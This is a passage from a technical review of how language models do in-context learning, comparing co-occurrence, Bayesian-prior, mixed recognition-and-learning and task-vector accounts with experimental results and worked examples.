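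They add that these results do not imply that transformers do in-context learning through co-occurrence. Large transformers usually improve with more demonstrations, whereas CBOW can get worse. In the table, *Kenya* is the only one of the prompt's five words that favours *Nairobi* over, say, *Cairo*, and it makes *Nairobi* 1.52 times as probable. With ten demonstrations, *Kenya* would be one word in 21, and *Nairobi* would be only 1.10 times as probable as *Cairo*. Wibisono and Wang found that CBOW's accuracy does fall as demonstrations are added. When half the training sentences contained one pair and half contained none, it answered every prompt correctly with two demonstrations, 34 percent with four and none with six.

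They also trained CBOW and a small transformer on the same artificial text about countries, their capitals and their three-letter Olympic codes. A code always came directly after its country, while a capital could be anywhere in the sentence. This table gives the accuracy of each model with one to five demonstrations.

| Model and task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, capitals | 81% | 82% | 78% | 73% | 65% |
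| CBOW, codes | 15% | 38% | 59% | 71% | 79% |
| Transformer, capitals | 0% | 15% | 34% | 22% | 7% |
| Transformer, codes | 100% | 77% | 78% | 97% | 99% |

The transformer did well on codes, which appeared in the training text in the same arrangement as in the prompt. It did badly on capitals, although the text paired them with their countries too. In a second experiment, single pairs always appeared with the capital as the first word of a six-word sentence and the country as the last, and a transformer got every capital prompt wrong. So co-occurrence is enough for CBOW, but a transformer also learns where words appear, which can prevent it from using a pairing that occurred many times in training.

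### Tasks that need word order

CBOW can't do some tasks. Suppose a prompt pairs words with their first letters, such as *cat c, dog d, elephant*. In ordinary text, *elephant* is unlikely to appear near a lone *e*, so CBOW has no strong association to use. CBOW also can't represent "the first one", because its prediction doesn't depend on word order.

Wibisono and Wang reduce this problem to sequences of the form *a b c a*, where the last token repeats the first. A single-layer model without position markers receives the same information from *a b c* as from *b a c*, so it can't correctly predict *a* after the first and *b* after the second. In their experiment, a one-layer transformer scored 30 percent without position markers and 100 percent with them. A five-layer transformer scored 89 percent without markers, because stacked layers can partly recover the order.

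Position alone wasn't enough, since accuracy was zero for tokens that had never come first in a training sequence. In a related test, with patterns such as *a b a c d c*, models learned to continue the pattern with new combinations of tokens, as long as any irrelevant tokens in the training text came between the repeating blocks. Scattering irrelevant tokens through the blocks mostly removed this ability. Models trained on *a b a* patterns always failed when the prompt demonstrated *a b b*, however many examples it contained. These models had learned something more abstract than co-occurrence, but it was still closely tied to the patterns in their training data.

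### When a probable answer beats the correct one

Co-occurrence concerns pairs of words, but text statistics can also favour whole answers. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should do worse on improbable text, even in tasks where only one answer is correct. They begin with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

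The prior, $P(\text{output})$, is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the input. The likelihood, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, is how probable this input would be if that answer were the right one. When a model decodes a cipher, the likelihood should be zero for every wrong answer, which would make the prior irrelevant. But a neural network rarely produces probabilities of exactly zero. If a wrong answer has even a small likelihood, a high prior can make it more probable than the right one.

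For example, GPT-4 had to decode a message saying that some people's names *were chanted for security reasons*, and it wrote *changed* instead of *chanted*. Suppose the sentence with *changed* is 100 times as probable in ordinary text as the one with *chanted*. The table compares the two sentences at three invented levels of noise in the likelihoods.

| Likelihoods | *chanted*: likelihood × prior | *changed*: likelihood × prior | Probability of *chanted* |
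|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 100 = 0 | 100% |
| Slightly noisy | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 91% |
| Noisier | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 31% |

In the last row, the likelihoods favour the right word by 45 to 1, yet *changed* comes out more than twice as probable.

McCoy and colleagues derive three factors from this argument. The probability of the output matters whenever the model has any uncertainty that the prior could resolve. The probability of the task matters because a model trained on few examples of a task learns noisier likelihoods for it. They expect the probability of the input to matter less often, because networks usually handle new inputs of a familiar kind. It should matter most when the answer depends on something the model must have memorised about that input, such as a person's birthday.

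Their tests of five models from 2023 and 2024 largely confirmed this. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it scored 97 percent if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 percent if it was an improbable one. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct number appears in text than to how large the number is. The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks but a large one on the birthday task.

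McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for language models, not impossible. Step-by-step prompting and larger models raised accuracy without removing the pattern. Training a model to reason helps more with rare tasks than with improbable answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers. It was still much more accurate at decoding ciphers when the message was probable (92 percent, against 47 percent for the least probable messages), but it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of their standard tasks. A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on some harder items.

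Like the hidden-task view, this argument uses Bayes' rule, but it puts the prior on the answer instead of the task. Enough demonstrations can overcome the prior on the task that Xie and colleagues describe, whereas the prior on the answer that McCoy and colleagues describe can cause errors even after the model has identified the task correctly. McCoy and colleagues also point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show this sensitivity, so it isn't specific to next-token prediction.

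Part of such a prior is visible inside the network. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the last step of the computation, where a model turns its final hidden state into a score for each token. In four families of models, they found a single direction in this space that encodes how common each token is in text. The amount of a hidden state that lies along this direction, which they call λ, lets them split the prediction in two:

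$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda} \times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{frequency}}(w)$ is the token's share of all the tokens in the text, and $L_{\text{context}}(w)$ is everything else that affects its probability. If one token is 100 times as common as another, the first factor favours it by 100 to 1 when λ is 1, by 10 to 1 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0.

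On Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the passage went on. It stayed high in a small Llama model when the words were in random order, and it jumped back up when a passage switched to another article partway through. Larger models generally had a lower λ, and in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model it fell below zero, which penalises common tokens. Liu and colleagues also found that lowering λ directly could improve a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems, while raising it made them worse.

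These results support McCoy and colleagues' claim that models fall back on text frequency when they are uncertain. They also suggest that this effect is limited, since a large model with an informative prompt should depend little on how common individual words are. But λ covers only the frequency of single tokens. The rest of the prediction can still favour common phrases and pairings, such as "names" with "change" rather than "chant".

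### What this predicts for rare patterns

If *Nairobi* and *Kenya* appeared together no more often than chance in the invented counts, the ratio for that pair would drop from 8 to 1, and the overall score for *Nairobi* would fall from 2.00 to 1.32. *Cairo*, or any other capital with average associations, would have the same score. *Paris* and *Tokyo* would still favour a capital, but the scores would not show which one. Further demonstrations would raise *Nairobi* and *Cairo* equally.

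On this view, errors should depend on how often the words and pairings involved occur, and more demonstrations may not remove them. McCoy and colleagues' argument leads to a similar prediction for improbable answers. Demonstrations can clarify which rule applies, but they don't make an odd sentence more probable as English, and they may do little to correct noisy likelihoods. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, the probability of the task and of the example still affected accuracy when the prompt contained several worked examples.

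By contrast, if the hidden-task view is right, a few clear demonstrations should be enough for a rare task whose steps the model can carry out. Researchers can distinguish the views by holding the task fixed while varying how common the words are, as Niu and colleagues did with copying, or how often two terms appear together, as Merullo and colleagues did with facts.

### Learning that goes beyond counts

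*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how networks connect words to scenes, provides some of the clearest evidence that co-occurrence counts don't explain everything. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening as well as what people said. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so to an untrained network, *book* in the notes and *book* in speech were as different as any two different words.

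They then tested whether a note saying that a child had asked for a new book made the spoken word *book* more probable after *I love this*. For comparison, they replaced *book* in the note with another noun, such as *toy*. The measure for each noun was

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{spoken word} \mid \text{matching scene})}{P(\text{spoken word} \mid \text{other scene})}\right]$$

which is positive if the matching scene helps. For 100 nouns, they compared $G$ with the number of 512-token stretches of training text that contained both forms of the noun. If the network were only absorbing co-occurrences, that count should keep predicting which nouns had the largest gains.

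In transformers, the count predicted the gains only early in training. Its predictive power rose sharply and then fell, while the gains kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer design that doesn't use standard attention, and in a transformer trained on conversations about photographs. In LSTMs, the count predicted the gains better and better, but the gains stayed small.

Wu and colleagues traced the transformer's later improvement to a few attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. These heads carried information from the noun in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, switching off about seven of them raised the average surprisal (−log p) of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76. CBOW has no similar mechanism because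 it weights every word in the prompt equally.

But all 100 nouns were frequent in the training text. The count may have stopped predicting the gains because every noun had already appeared in both forms often enough. If so, the count could still matter for rare nouns. The heads also depend on the network having learned that the two forms of *book* belong together, which it had to learn from text containing both. In a related result on ordinary text, Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions moved during training away from the frequencies of single words and short phrases and towards those of longer phrases. Larger models moved further from the frequencies of single words and short phrases. The frequencies of longer phrases are still word statistics, though richer than pair counts.

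Word vectors, which models learn entirely from co-occurrence, also pose a difficulty for the prediction about rare pairings. In many such models, subtracting the vector for *man* from the one for *king* and adding *woman* gives roughly the vector for *queen*. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose an explanation for an earlier finding that such analogies survive even if researchers remove every direct pairing of the masculine and feminine words from the text. In their theory, each word has a set of attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute affects which other words appear nearby. A model can then learn the right vector for *queen* from the hundreds of other words that appear near it, even if *king* never does.

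Karkada and colleagues found the same robustness in the names of months. The word vectors for the twelve months form a circle, in calendar order, and the circle remained even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear alongside each month. *Snow* and *skiing*, for instance, would go with *January* and *February*, and *beach* with *July*.

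So a model can have statistical evidence about a pair of words even when the count for that pair is low, and a hidden variable and a table of co-occurrences can be two descriptions of the same regularity, as with the evening in the bar. The robustness depends on the words appearing in many other contexts, as the names of months do. If the training text mentions a star only a few times, there are far fewer neighbouring words from which a model could work out the star's constellation.

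## The view that models both recall trained tasks and learn new ones from the prompt

Suppose a prompt labels a dozen sentences about restaurants, with *bar* after each complaint and *foo* after each compliment, and ends with a new complaint. No training text taught the model that *bar* means a bad meal, so it can't answer by recalling a stored task or a familiar pairing of words. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that three models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters can handle such prompts.

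On the mixed view, which Yan and colleagues hold, a model can use a prompt in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named them. Task recognition means identifying from the prompt a task already learned in training, and task learning means picking up a mapping that was not. They define pure recognition by the information it ignores:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

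On the left, the model is given each input paired with its label, while on the right it is given the inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations doesn't change the answer. For example, a set of film reviews and the words *positive* and *negative* are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, however they are paired.

### Correct, random and arbitrary labels

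This definition leads to a test in which the inputs stay the same and only the labels change.

| Demonstration | Correct | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull, endless film | negative | positive | 1 | positive |
| I laughed all the way through | positive | positive | 0 | negative |
| The worst sequel yet | negative | negative | 1 | positive |

Random labels contain no usable mapping, so any remaining accuracy must come from training. With arbitrary labels, the model can answer only by using the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt. With flipped labels, that pairing contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words.

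Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) introduced the random-label test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Giving the demonstrations random labels instead of correct ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97 percent of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

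Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Demonstration sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by another 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The kind of text, the set of possible labels and the format are the clues a model would need to recognise a task. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the mappings from inputs to labels in training, and suggested that in-context learning may fail on tasks where training didn't supply the mapping.

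The experiment doesn't fully support that suggestion, because most of the datasets involved familiar kinds of task, in which a model has little to gain from the labels. A person who knows English and sees a few mislabelled film reviews will also keep calling good reviews positive, but this doesn't show that the person can't learn a new labelling rule.

Pan and colleagues therefore added arbitrary labels, assigning symbols to classes anew for each prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly and gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the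 largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well on arbitrary labels as on correct ones. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Arbitrary labels still leave room for recognition. A model that learns "*1* means a bad film" already knows from training how a bad film review differs from a good one, and the prompt only has to attach a symbol to each class. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Gao and Gao's results fit this description well, since their models match the class of the new sentence with the classes of earlier ones and copy the label. In one of their tests, they replaced a single demonstration sentence with one of the opposite class, and the odds of the expected label fell about eighteenfold. A different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only 8 percent.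 So the pairing matters a great deal, but it works through a distinction that the model brought with it. (The same swap had a much weaker effect in a Llama model.)

The evidence on flipped labels is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot reverse labels such as *positive* and *negative*, because training has fixed what these words mean. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only about 1.2 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a given text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned to flip sentiment labels for financial news, but needed far more demonstrations than it did to take on a persona.

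Some of this disagreement may come from how the behaviour is measured, because a model can improve with flipped demonstrations long before it reverses its answers consistently. Gao and Gao also split a model's preference for one label over another into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the label words. When the two parts favour different labels, the stronger one determines the answer, and a larger model or a longer prompt can change which is stronger. Gao and Gao found flipped-label behaviour among models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Wei and colleagues had seen it only in large models in 2023.

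### Two abilities in one training run

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two abilities to different attention heads, which raises the question of whether they interfere with each other during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested for this interference in models with publicly released versions saved throughout training. They tested 16 intermediate versions and the final version of each model, using random labels to measure recognition and arbitrary labels to measure learning.

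They counted an interval between two versions as competition if one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one point. They measured its intensity as the loss divided by the gain. For example, if recognition drops four points while learning gains two, the intensity is 2. Competition occurred in every model they examined, and in some models in more than half of the intervals. Models with higher average intensity tended to be worse at ordinary in-context learning by the end of training, with a correlation of −0.59.

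This is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and the correlation rests on a small number of models that differ in many other ways. More practically, Wang and colleagues combined two versions of a model, one best at recognition and one best at learning. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model more than twice their total size. The final version of a model evidently doesn't always keep the best of both abilities.

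### How many tasks before a model can learn a new one?

When a model is trained on natural text, nobody can be sure that a task is new to it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training small transformers only on linear regression. Each task is a list $w$ of eight numbers. A sequence contains up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise, and the network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

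The experimenters drew $M$ tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution before training. Each training sequence used one of these tasks, and all were used equally often. The experimenters could then test the network on new tasks from the same distribution.

Two ideal methods serve as yardsticks. If only the $M$ training tasks can occur, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{seen}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}}$$

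Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. If any task from the bell-shaped distribution can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression, which needs no list of tasks:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, the entries of $y$ are the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ordinary line-fitting with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero.

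With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the weighted average. It did very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the weighted average's predictions did. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more sequences per task. With up to roughly 16,000 tasks, this encouraged memorising. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra training on the same limited list brought the network closer to ridge regression. They call this point the task-diversity threshold. When they increased the length of $w$ from 8 to 32 numbers, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000, although a list of tasks that covered the whole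 space would have to grow exponentially with that length.

The result is a problem for the hidden-task view as Xie and colleagues stated it, under which new tasks have a prior of zero and can't be learned. The network in this experiment learned them by falling short of the lowest possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues also compared the network with a version of the weighted average that blurred each training task by the best possible amount. The network still did better on new tasks, so a blurry memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the result. The failure of Xie and colleagues' models on concepts absent from training also seems less decisive now, because those models had trained on only five concepts.

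### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why training would produce a method that predicts the training data less well than another available method. They trained small transformers in three settings. In each, they drew $D$ tasks from a broad distribution and trained only on those, with $D$ ranging from 4 to 4,096.

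One setting is the regression problem. In another, the network is given a series of balls drawn with replacement from one of several urns, each with its own mixture of colours, and predicts the next colour. In the classification setting, each sequence lists items labelled 0 or 1 and ends with a noisy copy of one of them. The network has to supply the label for this last item, and can either remember it from training or take it from the matching item in the sequence.

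All three settings have a memorizing predictor $M$ and a generalizing predictor $G$:

$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid s_{<i})\, f_{w_d}(s_i), \qquad G(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i)\, dw$$

Here $s_{<i}$ is the sequence so far, and $f_w(s_i)$ is the probability of the next item under task $w$. Both predictors average this probability over tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. The memorizing predictor averages over only the $D$ tasks in the training data, while the generalizing predictor averages over every task that the broad distribution can produce.

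Take a network trained on just two urns. Urn 1 is 70 percent red, 20 percent blue and 10 percent green. Urn 2 is 10 percent red, 20 percent blue and 70 percent green. The generalizing predictor treats all mixtures as equally likely beforehand, which leads to a simple rule:

$$G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of draws of colour $k$ so far, $n$ is the total number of draws and $m$ is the number of colours.

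Suppose the first four draws are red, red, blue, red. Urn 1 produces this sequence with probability 0.7³ × 0.2 = 0.0686 and urn 2 with probability 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002, so the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to urn 1. Now suppose the draws are blue, blue, blue, red, from an urn the network has never seen. Urn 1 would produce this sequence with probability 0.0056 and urn 2 with probability 0.0008, which makes urn 1 seven times as likely as urn 2. The table gives each predictor's forecast for the next ball after each of these sequences and after a longer run from the new urn.

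| Draws so far | Predictor | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | Memorizing | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 red, 1 blue | Generalizing | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 1 red, 3 blue | Memorizing | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 red, 3 blue | Generalizing | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| 15 red, 80 blue, 5 green | Memorizing | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 15 red, 80 blue, 5 green | Generalizing | 16% | 79% | 6% |

On the familiar urn, the memorizing predictor has the exact mixture after four draws, while the generalizing predictor's estimate is still somewhat inaccurate. On the new urn, the memorizing predictor never gives blue a probability above 20 percent, because both urns it memorized are 20 percent blue. More draws raise the probability it assigns to urn 1, and after a hundred draws it still predicts red.

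To see which predictor a trained network $h$ resembles, Wurgaft and colleagues compute a relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)} + 1\right)$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. A relative distance of 0 means the network matches the generalizing predictor $G$, and 1 means it matches the memorizing predictor $M$. If the two predictors are 0.4 apart and the network is 0.3 from $G$ and 0.1 from $M$, the relative distance is 0.75. A network far from both predictors could still get a relative distance near the middle, so the researchers also checked the absolute distances.

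In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first came close to the generalizing predictor. With further training, it moved towards the memorizing one, getting worse at new tasks as it improved on the tasks it was trained on.

### Why generalize first and memorize later?

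Wurgaft and colleagues explain this drift as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training data, but a network needs more machinery to implement it. In the urn setting, it has to store the mixture of every urn, whereas the generalizing predictor only needs to count. They treat the network's output as a blend of the two predictors and write the log-odds of memorizing over generalizing as

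$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\left[K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G(D)^{\beta}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the loss that memorizing saves. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which they estimate by compressing the code and data that each needs and taking the size of the result. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. A positive $\alpha$ means that the evidence from training builds up more slowly than the number of steps.

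Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the simpler predictor gets more weight. The loss term grows with $N$, while the complexity term stays fixed. With made-up values of 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.1 for $\gamma \Delta L$ and 20 for the complexity term, the log-odds are 0.1√N − 20. They are −10 at 10,000 steps, when the model almost purely generalizes. They reach zero at 40,000 steps and +10 at 90,000, when the model almost purely memorizes.

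Adding tasks delays the switch for two reasons. A longer list of tasks is more complex to store. It also covers the space of possible tasks more densely, which makes the two predictors' forecasts more similar, so memorizing lowers the loss by less. If the complexity term in the example rises to 30 and $\gamma \Delta L$ falls to 0.05, the switch comes at 360,000 steps, nine times as late. In the urn experiments, 100,000 steps were enough to study the switch with up to 128 tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues ran 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. Even then, the last two switches didn't quite match the formula's predictions.

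The formula fits very well given that it has only three adjustable constants. Its predictions had an average R² of 0.97 in regression, agreed with the networks' answers 92 percent of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. They were also accurate for combinations of task number and training time that weren't used in the fit. The measure of complexity is the weakest part. For three of the classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalizing code by five to get a good fit, and the size of compressed Python code is at best a rough guide to how hard an algorithm is for a transformer to implement.

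Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold proposed by Raventós and colleagues, who hold that a network above it only gets closer to ridge regression with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that such a network can approach the memorizing predictor at the same time, and faster. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept shifting towards memorizing even while the networks still did well on new tasks. They suspect that every network above the threshold would eventually switch to memorizing if trained long enough.

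This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold for their own small network between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, well above 256 or 512, and it didn't move when they trained four times as long. The two setups differ in other ways, though. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the time to the switch could grow without limit if the two predictors become nearly identical. Either way, a network trained on enough different tasks remains able to learn new ones for as long as anyone is likely to train it.

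The two groups also describe the general method differently. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian, given a prior that covers all possible tasks and a preference for simple methods. As with the martingale tests, whether the method counts as Bayesian depends largely on which prior one allows, but here the prior must at least yield numerical predictions that could prove wrong.

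### What this predicts for rare tasks

In all these experiments, every training task was equally common, so to predict what happens with rare tasks we have to extend the trade-off to individual tasks. Storing a rare urn takes as much room as storing a common one, but it reduces the loss less because the rare urn seldom appears. A network under pressure to stay simple should therefore store the common tasks and handle the rare ones with whatever general method it has. Dalla Riva's result about which distinctions a simple network gives up first is consistent with this prediction.

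A model can then still do a task that was too rare for it to store, if the prompt contains enough information to learn the task and the model has a general method that covers it. If either condition fails, the model does a familiar task instead. For example, the network that has learned only two urns answers confidently as though the balls came from urn 1, and its confidence grows with every draw. Similarly, a model that had stored rot-13 but not the 2-place shift might decode a 2-place message as rot-13.

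Learning a new task also takes more examples than recognizing a stored one. In regression without noise, each example gives one equation, so working out eight unknown numbers takes eight examples. If the only candidates are 64 stored tasks, one example is almost always enough to identify the right one. The mixed view therefore predicts a performance gap between common and rare tasks that is wide in short prompts and closes in longer ones.

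By contrast, the hidden-task view predicts that a few extra demonstrations will close the gap, while the co-occurrence view predicts that even many may not. A model's mistakes can also help show why it fails. If it is doing a familiar task instead of the rare one, its wrong answers should often be correct answers to the familiar task.

### Languages that nobody has seen before

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, used very simple invented languages to test the generality of the learning methods that large language models get from ordinary text. Each language is defined by a machine with three internal states that reads the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Every letter moves the machine to some state, and that state determines whether it accepts the string so far. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* stand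 for 0, 1 and 2, a machine could accept any string whose sum is divisible by three. The researchers generated the machines at random, so most had no such simple description.

Gupta and colleagues compared language models with n-gram models on two tasks. In one, the prompt shows a string of 30 letters with the machine's output, 1 or 0, after each letter except the last, and the model has to predict the missing output. In the other, the prompt shows 30 strings that the machine accepts, and the model has to complete a new string so that the machine accepts it. To predict an output, a 4-gram model takes the last three symbols, finds the same three earlier in the sequence and predicts the symbol that most often followed them. These are the average accuracies.

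| Method | Missing verdict | String completion |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 3-gram | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Best language model on each task | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| Best constant answer, or random letters | 68.9% | 53.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B was the best language model on verdicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on completions, but no language model matched the 4-gram on either task. Size helped little with verdicts, where models with 8 billion parameters did better than several much larger ones. Gupta and colleagues read Claude's reasoning about the divisible-by-three machine and found that it mostly worked like a 3-gram model. The reasoning included, for instance, the fact that *a* never changes the verdict, but not the sum.

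The models did learn something from these prompts, since nearly all of them beat the constant answer by a wide margin. The comparison also favours the n-gram models a little, because they were programmed to look in exactly the right place, while a language model has to infer the type of sequence from the prompt. But the gap still counts against the view that next-token training on ordinary text produces an all-purpose learner. The transformer architecture can do better. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work by Akyürek and colleagues, in which transformers trained on many languages of this type learned new ones from context better than n-gram models did. That fits the regression results, in which networks learned new tasks only when those tasks came from the same distribution as their training tasks.

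GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the newest model in the comparison, so the scores are weak evidence about the stronger models that have followed. It did much better when the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the sequence. Its accuracy on verdicts rose from 83.6 to 96.7 percent, matching the exhaustive search. On completions it rose to 87.5 percent, but Gupta and colleagues tried GPT-5 on only 30 machines, too few to separate that score from the 4-gram's 89.6. GPT-5 could therefore work out an unfamiliar machine from its verdicts, but it didn't treat the problem as one about machines when it saw only the sequence. At least on verdicts, it seems closer to having failed to recognize the task than to having been unable to learn it.

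## Whether language models hold a representation of the task and use it

When we say that GPT-5 failed to recognize a task, we assume that a model has an internal state that represents the task and is separate from the answer. The hidden-task view requires such a state, and the mixed view of Yan and colleagues requires one for stored tasks and another for new ones. On the co-occurrence view, a model can produce *Nairobi* directly from the words in the prompt, without such a state.

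### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this with prompts such as *Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →*, where the right continuation is *Yellow*. They proposed that the earlier layers compress the demonstrations into one vector at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. To separate the two stages, they used a form of activation patching:

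1. Give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, *Plum →*, and save the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer.
2. Start a new run on *Corn →* alone, with no demonstrations.
3. In the same layer, replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps information about corn out of the saved vector, and the new run prevents the later layers from attending to the demonstrations. If the model answers *Yellow*, the vector must have carried the information that the task is to name a colour. Hendel and colleagues call this vector a task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models reached with ordinary demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the query alone.

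They also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from prompts for the *-ing* form, the model gave the *-ing* form 95 percent of the time. The vector can therefore override the demonstrations in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply this information. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, such as *France Tokyo, Japan Paris, Kenya*, and replaced the output of that one head with its average. The head's score is the change in the probability of the right answer:

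$$\text{score}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{P},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - p(y \mid \tilde{P})$$

Here $\tilde{P}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. If the probability of *Nairobi* rose from 0.20 to 0.26, for example, the head would score 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged these scores over many tasks and kept the 10 highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs into a single function vector. They could then add this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

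The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper demonstrations.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 6% | 58% |
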